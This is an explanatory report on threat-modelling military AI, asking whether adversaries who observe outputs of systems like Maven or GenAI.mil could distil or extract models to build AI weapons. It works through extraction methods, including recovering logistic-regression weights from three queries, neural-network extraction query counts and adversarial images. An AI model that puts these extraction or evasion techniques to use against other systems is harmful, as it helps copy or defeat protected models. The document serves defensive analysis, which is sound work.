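# Threat models for military AI: what adversaries can learn from a model's outputs and whether it helps them build AI weapons

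## The question and the background it needs

A threat model is a written statement of what a system's owner wants to protect, who might attack it, what access the attacker would have, and what would count as a successful attack. Security engineers write threat models for banks, power grids and computer networks. Armed forces that use artificial intelligence (AI) need them too, and theirs must address an unusually hard question, which is whether a rival who can see a model's outputs could use those outputs to build AI weapons.

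Suppose an army uses a model to sort drone footage and propose targets. A rival cannot get into the army's computers, but it can see some of the model's outputs. It may have obtained leaked reports, watched a drone that the model steers, or subscribed to a public chatbot that the same company built from the same base model. The army then has to judge whether those outputs bring the rival closer to a weapon of its own, and by how much, given that the rival could also download a free model, hire engineers or buy a finished drone. The outputs' marginal contribution is what they add beyond the best of these alternatives. A threat model that leaves it out will overstate the danger of almost every leak.

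*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) raised this question in nearly the same words. The paper came from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and the messaging organisation Signal. It urged those responsible for military AI to consider whether an adversary could use observed outputs "in pursuit of AI armaments", but it gave the question only half a sentence and offered no method for answering it.

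The imagined army is close to current practice. The US military's Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops, combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps for commanders and analysts. Officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, about twice as many as in January, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer credited it with helping to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). These are the officials' own figures, and while they are good evidence of how widely the military uses the system, they don't show how often it picked the right target.

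Some of the models inside Maven are commercial. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes how the Pentagon moved Maven away from Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms, and quotes a senior official comparing the newer ChatGPT and Grok models that Maven's users have tried since. Versions of commercial models tuned for government also run on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified platform. A shared base model is a commercial model from which a company makes both a public product and a military version. It complicates the staff officer's job because a rival who cannot access the military version can still query the public one, and how much the two have in common after tuning varies by case.

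### Models, weights, queries and outputs

The central part of any such system is the trained model. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes it as a structure with adjustable parameters, numbering from a few to hundreds of billions. During training, a computer processes data and adjusts the parameters until the model's patterns match those in the data. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, engineers call the parameters weights, and they mainly represent the strength of connections between artificial neurons.

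Anyone who has a model's weights can run it on their own machines, study its internals and retrain it. Some developers publish the weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send queries. A query is an input someone sends to see how the model responds. An output is anything the model produces that an outsider can observe, such as a paragraph of text, the label "truck" on a photograph, a score of 0.93 beside that label, or a reasoning trace, the intermediate steps that some models write before they answer.

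In the field, an outsider often sees only the indirect result of a model's work. Lohn points out that a deployed system may chain several models together, with a human at the end who accepts or rejects the decision. A rival watching a self-steering drone therefore sees a turn to the left, which several models, hand-written rules and an operator may all have shaped. That turn is still an output, but it gives the rival much less information than a labelled photograph with a score would.

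There are two basic ways to take a model's abilities without permission: stealing its weights and distillation. If the model is a function *f* that turns a query *x* into an output *f(x)*, a thief who steals the weights has *f* itself, including its answers to questions nobody has asked yet. The theft requires a break-in or an insider. In distillation, the copier collects many pairs of *x* and *f(x)*, then trains a different model, *g*, until *g(x)* is close to *f(x)* on those pairs. IBM's definition, which TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* quotes, calls the original the teacher and the copy the student. Distillation also has an ordinary use in compressing large models into small, cheap ones. It is called adversarial distillation when someone does it against the terms set by the teacher's owner.

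Distillation doesn't require a break-in, and an account may be enough. But the copier also needs a student model, computers to train it, and some idea of what to ask. The student *g* is not guaranteed to agree with the original *f* on queries unlike those in the collection. The number of queries matters too. One official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil has no API, the interface through which software can send queries automatically. This slows down the staff and would also slow down anyone trying to copy the model from inside.

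Model extraction is the broader term for reconstructing all or part of a model from its answers. Researchers use the term loosely. Khlaaf and colleagues define it as training one's own model on another's outputs, which is distillation, while Lohn means building a close copy from recorded inputs and outputs. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, states that the best attacks recover a model almost perfectly, and that they work best when the attacker already knows something about it. Puscas cites a 2019 article on this point. A classifier that sorts pictures into a few categories is much smaller than a present-day language model, so the claim should not be carried over from such classifiers to language models.

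### Three meanings of "AI weapon"

An AI-enabled weapon is a weapon, or a system that selects or directs weapons, that needs a trained model to function. This definition covers very different systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI lists autonomous weapon systems, decision-support systems and cyber operations as separate uses, alongside logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis.

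Most people picture AI weapons as machines that find and strike targets. The *Rolling text* (2025) from the UN group of governmental experts (GGE on LAWS) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, though this wording is still provisional. In November 2026, states meeting in Geneva gave the group two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A rival who wants such a machine needs many parts besides a model, including an airframe, sensors, and a munition, and the model must be able to read the sensors in bad light and under jamming.

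The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy (2025) describes decision-support systems as computerised tools that analyse large amounts of data to inform decisions on targeting and the use of force. These systems, which include Maven, do not fire weapons themselves. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, compares them with autonomous weapons by where armed forces deploy each in the targeting cycle, the sequence of steps through which a military chooses and strikes a target. In practice the boundary between the two can blur. Puscas describes how operators come to follow a machine's wrong recommendations uncritically, and an officer who approves every proposal contributes little to the decision. Still, copying a decision-support model's analytic skill would not give a rival the satellites, drone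 feeds and intelligence reports that supply the model's data.

Cyber weapons are software for breaking into computers or damaging them, and a model can help by finding flaws or writing the code that exploits them. Its output is closer to a finished weapon here than in any other category, because both are text and nothing physical has to be built. The same leaked answers might therefore help a rival's cyber forces a good deal and its drone program hardly at all, a difference that a threat model misses if it treats "AI weapons" as a single category.

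### What an adversary may want from outputs

In an article from CSET, Neal Ziring, technical director of the Cybersecurity Directorate at the US National Security Agency (NSA), explains extraction with the example of a hypothetical government agency that has trained a model on highly sensitive data. An attacker queries it systematically to learn about the model, its behaviour or its training data. The attacker's aim may be to copy the model's ability, defeat the system or learn its secrets.

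Only copying is proliferation in the strict sense, the spread of a military capability to actors who did not have it. An adversary with a different aim can succeed without gaining a new weapon, as a scenario from Puscas shows. An armed drone is hunting a column of military vehicles, and an adversary who cannot break into its software paints military insignia on civilian buses and confusing marks on the real targets. The drone flags the buses and misses the column. Its operators notice in time and switch off the recognition software.

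Copying a model makes it easier to defeat. Lohn holds that extraction carries two risks, an unwanted copy and an easier path to every other kind of attack, and considers the second more serious for cybersecurity. An adversary with even an imperfect copy, known as a substitute model, can search it for weaknesses offline, as often as it likes, without the owner seeing the failed attempts. To show how cheap this search can be when the model is available, Lohn used free computing time and published techniques to alter a photograph of a Georgetown University building in ways the human eye would hardly notice. An image classifier labelled the original photograph a castle with 85.8 percent confidence and the altered one a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence.

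It is less obvious that defeating or spying on a model helps an adversary build one. A rival that studies where a targeting model fails also learns what the model relies on, which may help its own engineers avoid some approaches that fail, but this is a modest gain. Secrets extracted from the model could help more, depending on what they are. In a membership inference attack, the adversary tests whether a record it already holds was in the training data, so it gains intelligence but no new material for a model of its own. Model inversion, as Khlaaf and colleagues use the term, recovers training data that the adversary did not have and can use to train another model.

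Khlaaf and colleagues claim that AI systems generally use familiar software and hardware, and differ from one another in the data they learned from. How much an adversary gains by recovering training data depends on whether this is right. If it is, a few thousand recovered images of camouflaged vehicles with correct labels could help a weapons programme more than a long record of a chatbot's conversation. The claim is plausible for recognition models, because labelled military images are scarce, but weaker for general reasoning or coding ability, which developers also obtain through computing power and training methods.

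### How the concern developed

Concern about exposing military models to adversaries predates chatbots. In 2018 Google, under pressure from its employees, announced that it would not continue its work on Project Maven, the drone programme from which today's Maven Smart System grew. That year the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, published a white paper for the defence community. EFF advised militaries to avoid machine learning wherever adversaries could supply the input, directly or in some foreseeable indirect way, until researchers better understood how to defend against adversarial examples, data poisoning and model stealing. Taken literally, this advice would rule out using a recognition model with any camera over a battlefield, because the enemy controls part of what the camera sees. Armed forces did not follow it. The white paper discussed model stealing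 only as a way for an attacker to learn a classifier's structure by probing it, and so fool it more easily. It did not consider how the attacker might use the copied model.

US security agencies took up the subject to protect secrets and intellectual property. CSET's article lists extraction among the attacks that most concern them, and Ziring worried about the sensitive data behind a government model. The NSA announced an AI Security Center in 2023. General Timothy Haugh, then head of the agency, spoke of protecting intellectual property and defending models against improper use, in remarks published by the 315th Airlift Wing of the US Air Force. The NSA has since renamed the centre the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, using the administration's current name for AI. The centre's page warns that adversaries are using and testing tools against AI systems for military and economic advantage.

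Proliferation was discussed separately. Puscas's 2023 taxonomy sensibly places model extraction under cybersecurity and the spread of weapons under global security, but it has no category for the link between them. Discussion in Washington focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An executive order of October 2023, since revoked, imposed reporting duties on developers whose models took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

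Khlaaf and colleagues criticised this focus in 2024. They objected that almost no existing model crossed the threshold, and that commercial models were entering intelligence, surveillance and targeting while officials debated hypothetical biological weapons and bombs. They also argued that guarding weights would not stop the spread of military AI, since attackers can work from a model's outputs. Their evidence was uneven. They acknowledged that their deadliest examples, the Israeli systems Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, are not general-purpose models. Several of the examples that did involve general-purpose models were proposals and sales pitches, such as a suggestion that OpenAI's image generator could help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions. Commercial models now operate inside Maven, which strengthens the claim that such models are entering military use.

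Copying a model through its outputs has since happened on a large scale outside the laboratory. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese companies have run distillation campaigns against American models since at least late 2024.

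## First step: describe the system, its outputs and the adversary

The six Chinese companies targeted commercial models. An army can't tell whether its own systems are exposed in the same way until somebody has written down what each system does, what it outputs, and who could collect those outputs. The most useful description is a single sentence with seven entries: an *adversary*, with a certain *access* and *budget*, uses an *output channel* to obtain an *asset* for an *aim*, and has succeeded if it passes a *test*.

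### A threat statement that a test can prove wrong

Suppose an army has tuned a commercial model to identify vehicles in drone photographs, and the model's developer also sells a public product that answers questions about images. The army worries that a rival will use the public product to build its own recognition model. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Entry | What it settles | Example |
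|---|---|---|
| Asset | The ability or information that the owner wants to keep | Telling 12 types of armoured vehicle apart in drone photographs, including vehicles under netting |
| Output channel | The place where outputs become visible to an outsider | Answers from the public product that shares the army's base model |
| Adversary | Who is collecting | A company that supplies the armed forces of a rival state |
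| Aim | What the adversary wants the outputs for | Training a recognition model small enough to run on a strike drone |
| Access | How the adversary reaches the channel | Public accounts, some of them bought from resellers; no account on the army's network and no captured drone |
| Budget | What the adversary can spend | 500,000 queries, three months and $200,000, computing included |
| Test of success | The result that would count as a successful attack | On 2,000 unseen photographs, the new model identifies at least 80 percent of the vehicles, and at least 10 percentage points more than the company could have managed without the outputs |

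An army can run this test with two teams of engineers that have the same budget and time. The first team trains a model on the public product's answers. The second team can't use those answers, so it uses the best alternative it can find, perhaps an open-weight model, photographs from the internet and some paid labellers. Suppose the first team's model identifies 84 percent of the vehicles and the second team's identifies 81 percent. The copy works, but the outputs contributed only three percentage points, so the attack fails the test. A report that gave only the first figure would cause needless alarm. If the second team had reached only 60 percent, the outputs would have contributed 24 percentage points and the army would have a real problem.

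The second half of the test measures the marginal contribution. Authors are most likely to leave this half out because it doubles the work. The test still has limits. The army's engineers may be less skilled or less patient than the rival's, so a failed attack is only moderate evidence of safety. And a model that does well on photographs is still far from being a working weapon.

Strategy documents often contain a vaguer version, such as "Adversaries may exploit the outputs of our AI systems to advance their own military AI." No finding could contradict this statement, and either a single screenshot from a leaked briefing or a complete copy of the model would make it true. It doesn't help an officer decide whether to restrict accounts, ask the company to limit queries or do nothing.

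Changing one entry can change the whole exercise. If the rival wants to fool the army's recognition model instead of building its own, the test must measure how often the army's model fails on pictures the rival has altered, and the rival's own model becomes only a tool for that attack. Most systems will therefore need several statements, and keeping them separate is better than merging them into one that covers everything loosely.

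### Five uses, and who sees what comes out

| Use | Who can query it | What comes out | Who else can see the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | Staff with an account | Drafts, summaries, code | Whoever receives the document; administrators who keep the logs |
| Intelligence analysis | Analysts with clearance for the network | Summaries, labelled images, marks on a map | Readers of the report, allies, anyone with a leaked copy |
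| Decision support | Staff officers and commanders | Proposed targets, options, records of what a strike achieved | The chain of command and allies; the enemy sees the strikes that follow |
| Target recognition on a drone | Anyone who can put an object in front of the camera | Labels and scores for the operator; turns, dives and strikes | People on the ground; anyone who intercepts the video |
| Cyber-defence tool | The defenders, and attackers whose traffic it inspects | Alerts, blocked connections, diversions to a decoy | The attacker, who finds a connection open or closed |

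In the first three uses, generally only people with a login can query the model. But a drone's recognition model takes whatever its camera sees as a query, and the enemy can arrange what it sees. If an enemy unit parks a wooden tank in a field and watches the drone change course, it has sent a query and observed an output. Because the unit has to build the decoy, such a query costs perhaps thousands of times more than one typed into a chatbot, and the only output the unit observes is a single change of course.

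An adversary can also query a cyber-defence tool, and more easily, because every attempted break-in is a query and the attacker usually learns whether it got through. In October 2026 the US Army chose two companies for a $2.6 million pilot called Project Griffin, in which AI agents are to find intruders and neutralise them faster than people can. MeriTalk's *Army Launches Project Gatekeeper to Speed Commercial Software Cyber Reviews* quotes the Army's principal cyber adviser, who wants such tools to "detect, divert and deceive". Deception matters for the threat model because an intruder who is sometimes led into a decoy that looks like the real network cannot trust their own record of which attempts worked. A model trained on that record would learn some false information.

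The Maven Smart System belongs in two rows of the table. Terrill reports that it processes about six million pages of text a day, which is intelligence analysis. It is also a decision-support system, since ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, an article on the Pentagon's AI chief, describes a single interface in which users identify targets, weigh responses and track the outcome. A threat statement should therefore describe a use rather than a product. Maven's use is also spreading to supply chains, force readiness and budgets, and officials learned from the war with Iran that they needed a better view of their munitions stocks. A leaked answer about those stocks would be a serious intelligence loss but would not help anyone build a weapon.

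Access to Maven has also widened. Until October 2026, the Marine Corps' licence covered only certain commands, which had to use the military's secret-level network. The new licence lets every Marine command, including reserves, open accounts on any network its people are authorised to use. About 5,500 Marines had used the system in the month before an August training summit, so the entry for "who can query it" was already out of date by the autumn. Allies also use Maven, which adds users the owner did not vet.

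When a military uses a decision-support system, its adversary mostly sees the resulting strikes. The adversary can infer from a strike that someone chose the target, but not which other targets the software proposed, how it ranked them, or whether an officer overruled it. An observer who recorded every strike in a campaign would have thousands of outputs but hardly any of the inputs that produced them, and copying a model requires both.

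In intelligence analysis, the asset may not exist until someone asks for it. Garrett Lee, who sells security software to governments for Broadcom, gives a hypothetical case in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. A military organisation connects a model to its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records and deployment plans, all of them properly protected. Someone asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days, and the model combines the sources into a list of weaknesses that no single document contained. Lee has a product to sell, but his point is sound. An inventory of sensitive files would not include that list, so the asset entry has to cover what a system can work out as well as what it stores.

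### GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's office assistant, is a good practice case because officials have said a fair amount about it. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil, from OpenAI, and Grok for Government, from Starshield AI. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest authorisation for systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Anthropic's Claude was due to join them until the contract dispute. A federal judge ruled in late August that the Pentagon's measures against the company were illegal, but the 31 August launch went ahead without Claude.

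More than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use GenAI.mil. By May 2026 it had 1.3 million users, who had sent more than 57 million prompts, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). In July, *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reported 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, which are assistants that users set up for a particular task. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published on 24 September, gives the latest count. The earlier figures appear to count everyone who had ever tried the platform, so use has probably grown by more than the difference between those figures and the weekly count.

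The May figures work out to about 44 prompts per user over five and a half months, which gives a sense of scale for the budget entry in a threat statement. About 11,000 average users would together send the 500,000 queries in the example above over that period. One stolen account could not send that many without standing out, at least if someone is monitoring use, and without an API the thief would have to type them. Custom agents make such heavy use slightly harder to spot because they raise the normal level of traffic.

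The platform mostly produces text: chat answers, summaries of uploaded files, and research reports that draw on the web. It also keeps chat histories, so an intruder who takes over an account gets months of old answers without sending a query. Lopez reports in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users of Grok for Government can save "playbooks" that record how an office does its work. The Pentagon's AI office is also connecting the platform to GAMECHANGER, a search tool that holds more than 50,000 defence policy documents. The asset entry for GenAI.mil should rank the histories, playbooks and documents above the model's skill at writing memos, because that skill has many substitutes and a thief would probably value it less.

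Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that officials from both the Pentagon and OpenAI told reporters they don't want to use the platform's models for combat. OpenAI added that ChatGPT needs too much connectivity and computing power for that use. Oliverio (2026), in *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*, also separates GenAI.mil from the classified AI that the department is developing for operations. This separation exists today but could change. Edwards reports plans to take the platform to higher classification levels, and by November a Pentagon task force was embedding with military units and building tools for them with both GenAI.mil and Maven. A threat model for GenAI.mil should therefore be dated, and its owner should revisit it when the platform's classification level changes.

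### The public product that shares a base model

Anyone can subscribe to ChatGPT, but the public statements are ambiguous about how much it has in common with ChatGPT Mil.

A defence official told Nextgov that the military product is "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". The official was explaining where the department may put controlled information, so "separate" most likely describes the computers, accounts and storage. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) promises a custom version of ChatGPT on government cloud servers, and says that data from GenAI.mil stays there and does not train the company's public or commercial models. If OpenAI keeps that promise, soldiers' prompts cannot reappear in public users' chats. But the promise covers data moving from the military product to the public one, and the adversary here is interested in abilities that both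 products had from the start. The evidence about those shared abilities is thin, but it suggests a large overlap. The Pentagon advertised ChatGPT Mil as a familiar commercial experience, and its AI chief described the platform's models as real frontier algorithms inside a government environment.

If the public and military products overlap heavily, an adversary can use the public one to learn the military one's general abilities, such as how well it handles a long logistics plan, what code it writes, and which mistakes it keeps making. Some prompts that get around the public product's refusals may also work on the military version, though the extra safeguards could stop them. The public product does not reveal the documents the military version can access, its custom agents, the effects of any military tuning, or what its users have been asking. It reveals even less about models on classified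 networks. The Pentagon signed agreements for those models with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, in May 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. If a company tuned a model on classified data, it would differ more from the public version.

The two versions also become less alike over time. OpenAI began work on ChatGPT Mil in February, and the Pentagon launched it at the end of August after months of security tests. Companies release new frontier models several times a year, so paying members of the public may well have a more capable model than military users do.

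With the company's help, the owner can measure the overlap by sending the same few thousand queries to both versions and counting how often they agree. If they agree on 97% of office tasks but only 55% of vehicle photographs, the public product is a good stand-in for the office assistant and a poor one for the recognition model. An outsider can't run this comparison, so a rival that wants to defeat the military version can't know whether a weakness it found in the public product also exists in the military one. A rival that wants to acquire an ability doesn't need to know how the Pentagon's version would answer, because it can test its own copy directly.

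If the rival is after general ability, the outputs come from the company's public service, so the army in the example can't affect the attack by securing its own networks. The threat statement should still record the channel, because the army is a large customer and can ask the company to guard it.

### Grading the adversary and its access

The adversary entry needs more than a country's name, since the budget follows from it. Five grades cover most cases.

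- A **major state** has its own AI laboratories, computing power and intelligence services. It can try to steal weights, and it can train good models without anyone's help.
- A **state-linked company** has engineers and an ordinary business reason to buy queries in bulk. Its tie to the armed forces may be hard to prove, and China's procurement records are one of the few places where such ties become visible.
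- A **smaller state** has money and some engineers, but may find it quicker to buy a finished system than to build one.
- An **armed group** has commercial drones, a few capable people and little computing power. It will generally use whatever it can download.
- An **insider** has a legitimate account or works for the supplier. This is a position more than a level of resources, and an insider may be acting for any of the others.

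The threat model also needs to specify how the adversary gets the outputs. With a public account, the adversary chooses its own queries and can send many of them, but it is bound by the company's terms and its queries are logged. Buying access through a reseller gives it the same outputs, but the logs attribute the queries to someone else. An account inside the military network gives it access to the military version and the documents that version draws on, but heavy use is conspicuous. The adversary can also observe passively, by watching a drone or reading a leaked report. This leaves no trace in any log, but the adversary can't choose the queries and sees outputs in whatever order the war produces them.

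A captured device is the most valuable source for an adversary. The captor can run the model as often as it likes with nobody watching, and if it can read the weights from memory, it no longer needs outputs. Taking the weights is theft, which belongs in a separate statement with its own test. The owner can still replace the model on its remaining drones.

Five grades of adversary and five of access make 25 pairs, and no one would read a threat model that worked through them all. Most can be dropped quickly. A major state almost certainly has public accounts, but an armed group is unlikely to have an account on a secret network, and if it had one, it would more likely want convoy routes than training data.

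When choosing which pairs to keep, consider that adversaries better able to exploit a model's outputs tend to need them less. A major state is best able to exploit the outputs, but it also has the best alternatives, so they may add little. An armed group has poor alternatives and would gain a lot from a good model, but it is badly placed to train one. The outputs probably matter most to companies and mid-sized states that can train a student model but would struggle to match the teacher on their own. This is a starting presumption, to be corrected by applying the test of success.

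### What NIST, MITRE ATLAS and STRIDE leave out

Few security teams start from a blank page. Three aids are in common use, and nobody designed any of them for this question.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks whose current edition dates from 2025. It classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life at which they occur, the attacker's objective, and what the attacker knows and controls. It lists "query access" as one of the attacker's capabilities. For models that classify or predict, it places model extraction among the privacy attacks, next to membership inference. The taxonomy gives a team a shared vocabulary and helps it fill in the access entry. But it doesn't cover the attacker's identity, budget or plans for a copied model, so a student testing a web service and a missile bureau can fall into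 the same category.

ATLAS is a catalogue of the steps that attackers take against AI systems, with case studies. It was produced by MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, and is modelled on MITRE's older catalogue for ordinary computer networks. It distinguishes several kinds of access, including a query interface, a product that contains a model, and the physical surroundings from which a model takes its data, which is the kind used in the wooden tank example. It also covers extraction through a query interface. An analyst can use the NIST taxonomy to name an attack and ATLAS to trace it from reconnaissance to damage. However, ATLAS describes damage mainly in commercial terms. It treats the loss from a copied model as stolen intellectual property and includes no later step in which an adversary installs the copy in an aircraft.

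STRIDE is older and more general. Microsoft engineers devised it in 1999, and its letters stand for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team draws a diagram of how data moves through a system, marks the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and asks at each point which of the six could happen. The diagram is the best tool of the three for finding output channels, because drawing it requires the team to trace every report and log to its last reader. Extraction fits badly under information disclosure, because the user may be entitled to send each query and the harm comes from many queries combined. The diagram is also unlikely to include visible behavior, such as a drone's turn.

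| Aid | Entries it helps to fill | What it omits for military use |
|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | Access, part of the aim | Who the adversary is, and what it does with a copy |
| MITRE ATLAS | Access, output channel | The steps from a copied model to a weapon |
| STRIDE | Asset, output channel | Harm that builds up from permitted queries; behaviour that outsiders watch |

A team can reasonably start with a STRIDE diagram, check it against the routes in ATLAS and use NIST's terms in the write-up. None of the three covers what the adversary could have done without the outputs, so the team has to write the budget and the second half of the test on its own.

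### Sections 1512 and 1513

American law has begun to require some of this work. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, contains two sections on the security of military AI.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to adopt a department-wide AI security policy that addresses seven threats, including model extraction and data leakage. It doesn't define extraction, a term researchers use loosely, so the department can decide how much to cover. Readers who rely on a summary could miss extraction, because Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) omits it and describes section 1512 as covering counterfeit parts and data poisoning, which are in section 1513.

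U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) calls for a framework of physical and digital security standards for contractors, which the Defense Department must then impose through its procurement rules. The framework has to cover insiders, supply chains, tampering, and the "unintended exposure or theft" of AI systems or data. The technology it protects includes source code, training data and weights, but the list doesn't mention outputs or extraction by query. "Theft" could be read broadly enough to include extraction, but the section was evidently written to stop people from stealing files. One provision comes close to the method described here, because it makes security proportional to the risk that would follow if someone stole the technology or tampered with it. Judging what is proportional requires a statement of who would take the technology and what they would gain.

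Neither section clearly addresses a rival who distils the public version of a base model that the Pentagon also uses. Section 1512 governs the department's own policy, which doesn't bind a company's dealings with its other customers. Section 1513 applies to companies, but only for systems that the department has acquired.

The policy under section 1512 and a progress update to Congress under section 1513 were both due on 16 June 2026, and a report on the department's AI security practices was due on 31 August. Public accounts don't show whether the department met these dates. The law requires the update and the report to go to congressional committees but doesn't require anyone to publish them, so the lack of a public copy is weak evidence that the department missed a deadline. In *The NDAA*, published in July, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) urged Congress to be dogged in reviewing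 the June update. They suspected that the department would favour speed over security, and cited a January strategy memo from Secretary Hegseth containing the words "speed wins". Three weeks before the 31 August deadline, a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, described the report as still to come.

That article also mentions that on 13 July the Pentagon suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the scheme by which it checks contractors' security, and began a review to make compliance less burdensome. This affects section 1513 because Congress had told the department to build the new AI framework on top of existing schemes and gave this one as an example. The department may still write a good framework while that scheme is under review.

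A separate section of the act requires a standard method for assessing the department's AI models, including their security, by June 2027. Assessments are required only for systems that have at least 500 users a year and are no longer in development or testing. GenAI.mil and Maven easily qualify, but a recognition model that a small team is testing on a dozen drones would not, even though it may be the system whose copying would matter most.

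The 2027 act could fill some of these gaps, if it passes. By July both chambers had drafts with provisions on autonomous weapons and on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. If "incident" includes a suspicious pattern of queries, a reporting duty would help the department begin to collect evidence on how often people try extraction. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* describes House and Senate negotiators working on a common text. Congress had not agreed on a final version by 17 November, when Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the bill's future uncertain. Democrats were about to take control of both chambers, and the size of the defence budget was in dispute.

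## Second step: establish what can be copied by querying

Section 1512 directs the Pentagon to address model extraction but does not define the term, and the danger varies enormously between models. An adversary can reconstruct some small models completely from a handful of answers. With a large language model, the adversary can generally only train a different model to behave similarly, and some abilities transfer much better than others.

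### A model that three answers give away

Suppose a simple model estimates from two measurements, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, how likely it is that a vehicle is military. It multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds an offset *b*, and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + *b*)</sup>)

Statisticians call this logistic regression. The conversion is easy to undo because the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), equal the original sum. A copier who doesn't know the weights or the offset needs only three queries to find them.

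| Query (*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) | Probability returned | Log-odds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 1 | *w*<sub>1</sub> = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0.881 | 2 | *w*<sub>2</sub> = 2 |

The copier now has the whole model, and can calculate that the query (1, 1) would return 0.953 without sending it. A model of this type with *d* inputs has *d* + 1 unknowns, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries are enough to copy it, however many records the owner used to train it.

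The method depends on seeing the probabilities. If the model returned only the label "military" whenever *p* was at least 0.5, all three queries would produce the same label, and countless combinations of weights would fit. The copier would then have to search for the line where the label changes, which takes many more queries.

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues measured the difference by copying models they had trained themselves, some of them on Amazon's and BigML's commercial services. Copying a simple logistic model took 41 queries on average, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. Copying a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds. With only labels and no scores, the copies still matched the originals on more than 99 percent of possible inputs, but some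 took up to 100 times as many queries.

### Why large networks resist exact copying

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of such units, so the copier no longer sees the effect of each weight separately. The copier can still recover the weights exactly when there is only one layer between input and output. Many networks use units that stay at zero until their input passes a threshold and then rise in a straight line. Each threshold leaves a kink in the network's outputs, and the copier can work out the weights from these kinks.

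In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues used queries to copy small networks that read handwritten digits. About 150,000 queries to a network with 12,500 weights produced a copy that agreed with the original on all 10,000 test images. About 1.2 million queries to a network with 100,000 weights produced a copy that disagreed with the original on two images. The method needs the network's raw scores at very high precision, and it fails if the owner returns only labels.

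Both cases took about 12 queries per weight. At that rate a language model with seven billion weights would take 84 billion queries, and the method wouldn't work on it even then. In a deeper network the copier can't tell which layer a kink comes from and can't directly set the inputs of units in the middle. Small errors in the first recovered layer also grow in the next. Language models also take words as input, and a copier can't change a word by a millionth to see how the output changes. They also contain components that these methods can't handle.

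By a rough count, labels carry far too little information to reveal a large model's weights. Suppose the vehicle recogniser in the invented threat statement, which distinguishes 12 types, has 10 million weights stored at eight bits each, or 80 million bits in all. A label that picks one type out of 12 carries at most 3.6 bits, so the rival's full budget of 500,000 queries would yield at most 1.8 million bits, about a forty-fifth of what the weights contain. The rival may still end up with a good recogniser, because many networks with different weights can tell a tank from a truck.

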